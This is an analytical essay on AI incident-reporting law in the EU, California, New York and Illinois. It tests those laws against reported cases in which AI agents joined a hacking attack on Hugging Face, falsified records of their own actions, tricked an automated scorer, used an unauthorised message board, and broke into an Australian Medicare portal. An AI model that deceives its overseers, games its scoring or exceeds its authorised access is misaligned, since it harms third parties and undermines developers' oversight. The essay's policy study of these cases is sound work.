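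Developers may worry that a candid report will be used against them. The Code provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm page act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this principle will necessarily hold in practice. The American acts contain no such assurance, though New York's preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible.

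A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a European fine of up to $600 million, but a penalty of at most $1 million for a first failure to report in any of the three states. Only a state's attorney general can sue for the state penalties, so a hacked company can't claim them under the acts.

The American reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, but the fines apply only to "large" ones, those with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up would pay no penalty under these acts for failing to report. Organisations that test models without training them have no duty to report. According to LawAI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which is one such tester, was among the organisations that announced serious containment failures last summer. If a frontier model escaped from a tester, the model's developer would have to report it, but only after finding out.

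### The missing federal process

The US framework does not fill these gaps. Axios reported that the final copy shown to companies in August had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that advanced models cause before release. It is unclear from the sources whether developers must tell officials privately. A private duty would be better than none, but victims could not rely on it because they could not find out that it existed.

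Congress had not acted either when Axios wrote in early September. No federal law specified what counts as an incident, how to report one, who should investigate or how long an investigation should take, and the industry had no formal process of its own. Asked about the gap, a White House official said only that the administration was still working with companies to carry out the framework. Under the White House Accord, signed later that month, reports on the companies' controls and audits go to their own boards, not to victims or the public.

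Each state law lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, as long as the state has designated it and its incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. New York would still receive copies of the reports, and Illinois would also require independent audits. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standards would violate state law.

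A state could therefore, in principle, give legal force to a voluntary federal framework. This won't happen with the current one, because it is unpublished and state officials would have to read it to judge its standards. It also apparently has no public reporting standard.

The framework might even weaken California's law, SB 53, which does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the framework forbids participants to reveal what happens during a government review, and a model breaks out of its test environment during one, the developer could argue that it is not allowed to report the incident to California. The argument would fail if the framework isn't a contract, or if its confidentiality terms make an exception for reports that the law requires, as such terms often do. But California's officials would have trouble answering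 the argument without the framework's text.

### Hugging Face

Axios wrote that the state laws "don't capture what was seen with Hugging Face". That is true of most of the definition of an incident, but one part arguably covers the event.

The attack appears to fall outside SB 53's definition of an incident because it caused no injuries. Loss of control counts only when "causing death or bodily injury", and nobody has suggested that the damage came near the law's $1 billion threshold. The attack would not be excluded for starting in an internal test, since SB 53 covers a model from the moment its developer starts training it and the reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The definition also does not depend on who the victim is, so an attack on another company can count.

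The remaining part of the definition requires no harm. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring". Lawyers could disagree about almost every element of it:

- **Deception.** METR found that some agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, which looks deceptive. Using a message board that OpenAI had not authorised may have been only disobedient.
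- **Monitoring.** According to METR, the agents mostly wanted to trick the automated scorer. Whether a scorer counts as part of a developer's monitoring is unclear.
- **The exception for tests.** The definition excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was supposed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could answer that hacking normally involves deception.
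- **Risk.** The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents joined an attack on a real company, which supports that conclusion. But the falsified records were small trials and easy to spot.

On balance, OpenAI's duty to report was doubtful, though a cautious lawyer would have advised filing. If the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its agents' role, the report would have been due on 4 August. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one, because the report would be exempt from disclosure.

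New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July if its law had been in force. Unlike California's law, it covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". GPT-5.6 Sol was already on general sale, so it would presumably qualify, but the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking might not. New York's attorney general could argue that a model operates in the state when it breaks into a company based there, as Hugging Face is, but a court might also consider where the computers were located.

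The EU's Code covers the attack most clearly, since its five-day category includes "cyberattacks". OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. Its best defence would be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. That exemption covers the research model but not Sol. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but the Code applies even if a model led to a breach indirectly. The Code also commits its signatories to track incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, so OpenAI may have promised more than the Act requires. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time for missing the deadline, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August.

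### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is easier to assess under the American laws, but its location in Australia is not the reason. SB 53's definition has no geographical limit, so if a Californian developer lost control of a frontier model and somebody in Sydney died as a result, the developer would apparently have to tell California's emergency office. New York's limit concerns where the model is, not where the harm occurs, and Illinois has no comparable limit on its reporting duty.

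The case falls outside all three definitions for other reasons. Nobody was hurt. Deception counts only if it is "against the frontier developer", and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI, though it did get past the defences of Services Australia. Apparently, an AI agent can break into a foreign government's health portal and take non-public files without creating a reportable incident in any American state.

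Under the EU's rules, three things are uncertain:

- **Seriousness.** The Code covers a "serious cybersecurity breach", and its glossary does not define one. A break-in at a government health agency sounds serious. The agent took only some files from a statistics portal, however, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.
- **Location.** The Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the European market, and OpenAI could argue that a breach in Australia has none. The better reading is probably that the duty follows the model. Once a model is on the list of those with systemic risk, its developer must report serious incidents wherever they happen.
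- **The model.** The breach took place on 19 June, a week before OpenAI gave its first customers GPT-5.6. If the agent ran on that model or on another unreleased one, OpenAI could rely on the exemption for testing. If it ran on an older model already on sale in Europe, it could not.

If the duty did apply, OpenAI had to report within five days of learning of its model's role. It knew by 12 August, so the report would have been due by 17 August, when the Commission already had its enforcement powers. The AI Office would then have heard about the breach 24 days before Services Australia did, but the Code would still not have required OpenAI to tell the Australians.

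## What incident disclosure can and cannot achieve

A reporting law is only useful if somebody acts on the reports. Supporters of disclosure expect it to warn others, help investigators learn causes, make companies more careful, inform regulators, and let the public judge whether a company keeps its promises. California's first yearly summary of AI incidents isn't due until 2027, so most of the evidence on these benefits comes from older reporting systems in aviation, data security and hospitals.

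### Warning others

In the 1970s a United Airlines crew realised after landing that they had narrowly avoided an accident. United warned its own pilots but had no way to share what it knew with TWA, which then lost an airliner. The Flight Safety Foundation traces the idea of a national reporting scheme to that crash. The idea led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the space agency NASA has run since 1976 with money from the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics voluntarily report hazards. NASA's staff remove identifying details and alert the people who can fix the problem. According to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, the scheme receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

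A warning helps if it arrives before the hazard recurs and the recipient can act on it. Warnings in aviation usually meet both conditions, because a confusing approach to an airport stays confusing until someone changes the chart, and the airlines that fly there are easy to find. AI developers that test agents in similar ways are in a comparable position. For example, OpenAI's statement on the Hugging Face attack seems to have worked as a warning to Anthropic.

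Potential victims are harder to warn, because an agent could break into almost any organisation with an internet connection, and a description detailed enough to help defenders might also help criminals. A narrower aim is to warn people already affected by an incident, as American data-breach laws require. People who get a notice can freeze their credit or close an account.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested whether this works, using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. By the end of that period, 45 states had adopted such laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in complaints in a state after its law took effect with the change in states that had no law yet. They also allowed for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds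 of fraud.

In the published version, Romanosky and colleagues estimate that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. A working version gives 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The effect is probably real but small, and depends somewhat on the method. When they measured complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant.

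The effect may be small partly because few people act on a warning. Romanosky and colleagues note that after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 consumers took up free credit monitoring. In a survey they cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored notification letters. Organisations with security staff may do better, as Hugging Face did, although Services Australia was slow to look at OpenAI's email.

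### Learning causes

An incident report can also help people find out why something went wrong and prevent a repeat, but only if somebody investigates and somebody with authority changes something.

Aviation divides this work between two bodies. NASA looks for patterns across many reports but does not verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. It does not process accident reports. It forwards them to the National Transportation Safety Board, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. If a hundred pilots complain about the same runway sign, that is enough to show the sign is confusing, even if nobody checks their stories. But explaining a crash requires the wreckage, the recordings and the power to question people.

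AI has no equivalent of the board. The American state offices have no express power to investigate, and METR needed an invitation from OpenAI to do so. METR later corrected OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face attack, so a reporting scheme that relied on that statement would have passed on the wrong lesson.

Organisations can also collect reports without learning much from them. *Tracking Adverse Events* (Levy, 2012) summarised a federal study of American hospitals in which staff had reported 40 cases of harm to patients. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 and changed a policy after five. A follow-up published in 2025 found that hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 recorded cases for which there was enough information, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. These samples are small, and some of the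 harm may have had an obvious cause, but a duty to report clearly doesn't guarantee an investigation.

AI incidents should be easier to investigate than hospital ones in one respect. A developer that has kept the model and the records can run the model again under the same conditions, perhaps thousands of times, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation to see what went wrong. But the records have to be reliable, and outside investigators need to be able to run the model, which METR could not do.

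### Deterring carelessness

A company that has to disclose its failures has a reason to prevent them, provided it expects people to notice and to be able to harm its business. The US register of toxic emissions is an encouraging example. Factories that pollute above a threshold have to report how much they release. In research that Romanosky and colleagues cite, the firms whose share prices fell most after the reports were published went on to cut their emissions the most.

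The evidence from data breaches is more mixed. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed notification laws. The number of breaches is a doubtful measure, because these laws also increase how many breaches researchers can count. But the study also found no longer-term decrease in the misuse of data after breaches, which increased reporting explains less easily.

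Companies may find breaches affordable. The parent company of the retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records. A year later, its quarterly profits were up 47%.

AI developers may have even less to fear from their customers. When a shop loses card numbers, its own customers are at risk, and they can shop elsewhere. Hugging Face and Services Australia had no part in the tests and training that harmed them, and most of OpenAI's paying customers presumably lost nothing in either break-in. A customer might still worry about what else the company had overlooked. But if customers don't punish a developer for harming strangers, regulators and courts have to provide most of the deterrence.

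### Informing regulators

The best evidence that regulators can use reports also comes from data-breach laws. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) estimated the effect of each provision of these laws on identity theft reports. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari compared identity theft reports after adoption with a weighted average of reports from other states that had followed a similar path beforehand.

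| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | Down 5.6% |
| Duty to notify the state attorney general | Down 9.6% |
| Fixed time limit for notification | Down 9.3% |
| Right of victims to sue | Down 3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | Up 4.9% |

Telling the attorney general seems to do more good than giving victims a right to sue. Kesari attributes this to regulators' ability to investigate breaches and recover money for consumers. The estimates are rough because many victims of identity theft never report it and the data cover only about 20 years. The figure for time limits is especially uncertain because, by one of Kesari's two measures, the blended states matched the real ones much less closely for that provision than for any other.

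The benefit Kesari found may not carry over to the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws also require reports to state officials, but they don't require companies to notify the people affected. Data-breach laws do, so Kesari's result concerns adding a regulator to a system that already warns victims.

Regulators also have to receive the reports, and they often don't. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), identified 15 cases of harm that hospitals had recorded internally and were required to report to outside authorities, of which they had reported five. The same office's *Adverse Events* page lists a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay. LawAI argues in an essay on using AI to automate compliance that companies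 commonly give regulators inaccurate or outdated data and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account.

An AI regulator has one advantage over a hospital regulator, which is that there are only a few frontier developers but thousands of hospitals. A small office could get to know each developer and might notice if one stopped reporting.

### The incidents that never become reports

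Hospitals are useful for studying missed incidents because the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) had an independent count of patient harm. Its reviewers had already identified cases of harm in a national sample of US Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, and they then asked the hospitals for their own incident reports. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that those systems had captured only 14% of the cases.

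In 61% of all cases, staff did not think the event was something to report, and this accounted for most of the gap. In another 25%, they usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time.

The 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found a better capture rate, partly because it also counted harm that hospitals had picked up in other ways, such as by reviewing medical records. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals miss almost half of patient harm events* (2025), hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 cases they answered questions about, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

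AI developers face the same problem when they judge their own cases. The OpenAI staff who let a test continue after an alert in June may have applied their rules correctly. But a developer that has grown used to odd behaviour could sincerely believe it has nothing to report, just as a nurse who regards bedsores as part of a long hospital stay might not report them.

It is unclear whether companies should have to report every incident or be allowed to judge which ones to report. Kesari found that identity theft reports rose in states with no exemption for low-risk breaches. One possible explanation is that people who get a letter about every trivial breach may stop reading them. But an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, found that such exemptions increase identity theft. In any case, a regulator with trained staff would cope better than consumers with many minor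 reports.

A better remedy might be to copy the inspector general. An outside auditor could take a random sample of a developer's agent transcripts, look for incidents, and check how many the developer had found. This would measure how well the developer monitors its agents, and the auditor would not have to publish any transcripts.

### Why a rising count can be good news

The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own, and even people who run reporting schemes disagree about whether a rise is good. NASA took record numbers of aviation reports as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to Walsh's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* described a fall in reports to another aviation scheme as encouraging, although the foundation also planned to check that "Reporting Fatigue" was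 not the cause. Both interpretations may be right for their own schemes, but the count alone could not confirm either.

A count of reported incidents can be misleading because it can rise while the actual number falls. Suppose a developer's agents cause 50 incidents one year and 40 the next. The developer notices 20% of them in the first year and, after improving its monitoring, 50% in the second. If it reports everything it notices, its reported count rises from 10 to 20.

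| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 40 |
| Share the developer noticed | 20% | 50% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents nobody reported | 40 | 20 |

If a developer's incidents fall from 50 to 40 while the share it detects and reports rises from 20% to 50%, its reports double from 10 to 20, even though its unreported incidents fall by half. A newspaper that had only the reports might conclude that the developer had become twice as dangerous. If a rival made the opposite change, its reports would fall from 20 to 10 and it would seem to have improved, even though its incidents had risen from 40 to 50.

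To estimate the number of incidents, a reader has to divide the number of reports by the detection rate. Twenty reports would mean 40 incidents if the detection rate were 50%, but 100 if it were 20%. Developers could estimate the rate by staging incidents and counting how many their monitoring catches. If it caught 10 out of 20, the best estimate would be 50%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Twenty reports would then be consistent with roughly 27 to 74 incidents, which is too wide a range to show that the second year was better than the first. If monitoring caught 100 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 35 to 47. These ranges leave out chance variation in which real incidents the developer notices, and they assume that staged incidents are as easy to spot as real ones, which may not be true.

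The example also lacks a denominator, a measure of how much the agents were used. If the developer ran its agents a million times in the first year and two million times in the second, incidents fell from 50 per million runs to 20, a much larger improvement than the fall in the totals. In aviation, analysts can divide accidents by flight hours. To calculate a similar rate for AI agents, outsiders would need each developer to publish its number of runs, preferably split by type, since an agent that books restaurants has fewer chances to break into a government portal than one that practises hacking.

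### A reason not to look

In the example, the developer that improved its monitoring ended up worse off, because it paid for the monitoring, wrote twice as many reports and got worse headlines. A reporting duty that starts only when a developer discovers an incident also discourages monitoring, because the developer can avoid the duty by not looking for incidents. Even without intending to avoid the duty, managers with a limited budget may keep postponing a project that can only bring them bad news.

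In aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA can avoid an FAA penalty. According to NASA, the violation must have been inadvertent, must not involve a crime or an accident, and must be the pilot's first proven violation in five years. The pilots' association AOPA says in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file a report to get this protection.

The same incentive would work less well for AI developers. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace usually finds out soon, and the waiver gives the pilot a reason to report it. A developer often learns that an agent has misbehaved only by searching the logs, and a waiver for reporting known incidents gives it no reason to search. Regulators could instead set lower penalties for incidents that a developer finds through its own searches and promptly reports, and higher penalties for incidents that someone else finds first. OpenAI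 would have done fairly well under such a rule in the Medicare case if it had told Australia as soon as it knew about the breach.

### Confidential reports and public ones

The main argument for confidentiality is that people are franker when the reader can't punish or embarrass them. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its role as an enforcer would discourage people from trusting the aviation scheme, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, except for those about accidents and crimes. *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* records that the scheme received more than 470,000 reports in its first 23 years without breaching anyone's confidentiality.

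LawAI sees a similar problem for the AI Security Institute that Germany decided to set up in June 2026. The institute is starting out inside two agencies that also enforce rules on AI or information security. LawAI warns that developers may hesitate to give the institute confidential access if one of those agencies could use what it learned to seek enforcement action under the EU's AI Act. It suggests that the institute share general findings with the enforcers but not information about particular developers.

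The aviation record is strong evidence that a confidential scheme can attract reports. It is weaker evidence that the reports are franker than public ones would have been, because pilots also file them to get the waiver. Confidentiality will probably work less well for AI, for at least two reasons. The reporter would usually be a company with lawyers, not a pilot worried about a licence. The industry is also so small that a company's identity is hard to hide. NASA can describe a near miss without revealing which of many thousands of pilots was involved, but a notice about hundreds of agents attacking a platform that hosts AI models would reveal the company even if it left out the name.

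Confidential reporting can also keep the public from learning about an incident, a drawback that is easy to overlook in aviation because crashes are public anyway. If the Hugging Face attack had been reported only to a confidential register, other developers might have received a warning with the names removed. But Australia's parliament would not have known to ask OpenAI about it, and journalists could not have compared the warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June with what the company did next.

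Aviation combines the two approaches by keeping reports of hazards and near misses confidential and leaving accidents to a separate investigator. AI regulators could make a similar distinction based on whether an incident harms outsiders. When an agent gets into someone else's system, the developer would have to tell the victim at once and publish a short notice giving the developer's name, the date and the type of system, without details that would help an attacker. When an agent does something alarming but stays inside the developer's systems, the report could remain confidential. Under this rule, the break-ins at Hugging Face and Services Australia would have been made public, while the takeover of an internal OpenAI system on 5 July would have been reported confidentially. That report might have prompted other developers to check their own tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

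Developers would still have to decide how to classify each event, and some would be tempted to call a break-in a near miss. But a harmed outsider who learned of the break-in could contradict them, which no one can do when a developer misclassifies an event inside its own network.

### Judging whether a company kept its promise

Public disclosure has worked well where the public also had a standard to judge by. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie, who found that after restaurants had to display their hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and fewer people got sick from food. The grades were easy to use because inspectors applied the same scale to every restaurant. An incident disclosure is much harder to use because the company usually describes its own failure, and readers have to look elsewhere for the standard it was supposed to meet.

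Incident disclosure sometimes lets outsiders compare an incident with a company's promise. The White House Accord, for example, includes a promise of controls against unintended hacking. If a signatory's model broke into a hospital in 2027, anyone could compare the break-in with that promise. The comparison would not prove that the company broke its promise, because sensible controls can fail. But a reporter could ask which control had failed, whether the external auditor had tested it and what the board committee had heard about it.

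With the unpublished US framework, even a full disclosure would leave readers stuck. Suppose a covered model breaks into a company's systems during the 30-day government review, and the developer publishes everything it knows the next day, including the cause. There are at least four possibilities:

- The developer broke one of the framework's rules on storing or monitoring the model, so it should answer for the break-in.
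- A government tester broke one of those rules, so the tester's agency should answer for it.
- Everyone followed the rules but the rules were too weak, so the officials who wrote them have some explaining to do.
- The framework has no rule on the subject, which may be an oversight or something the companies asked for.

More detail about the break-in would not tell readers which of these was true, because they would still be missing the rules.
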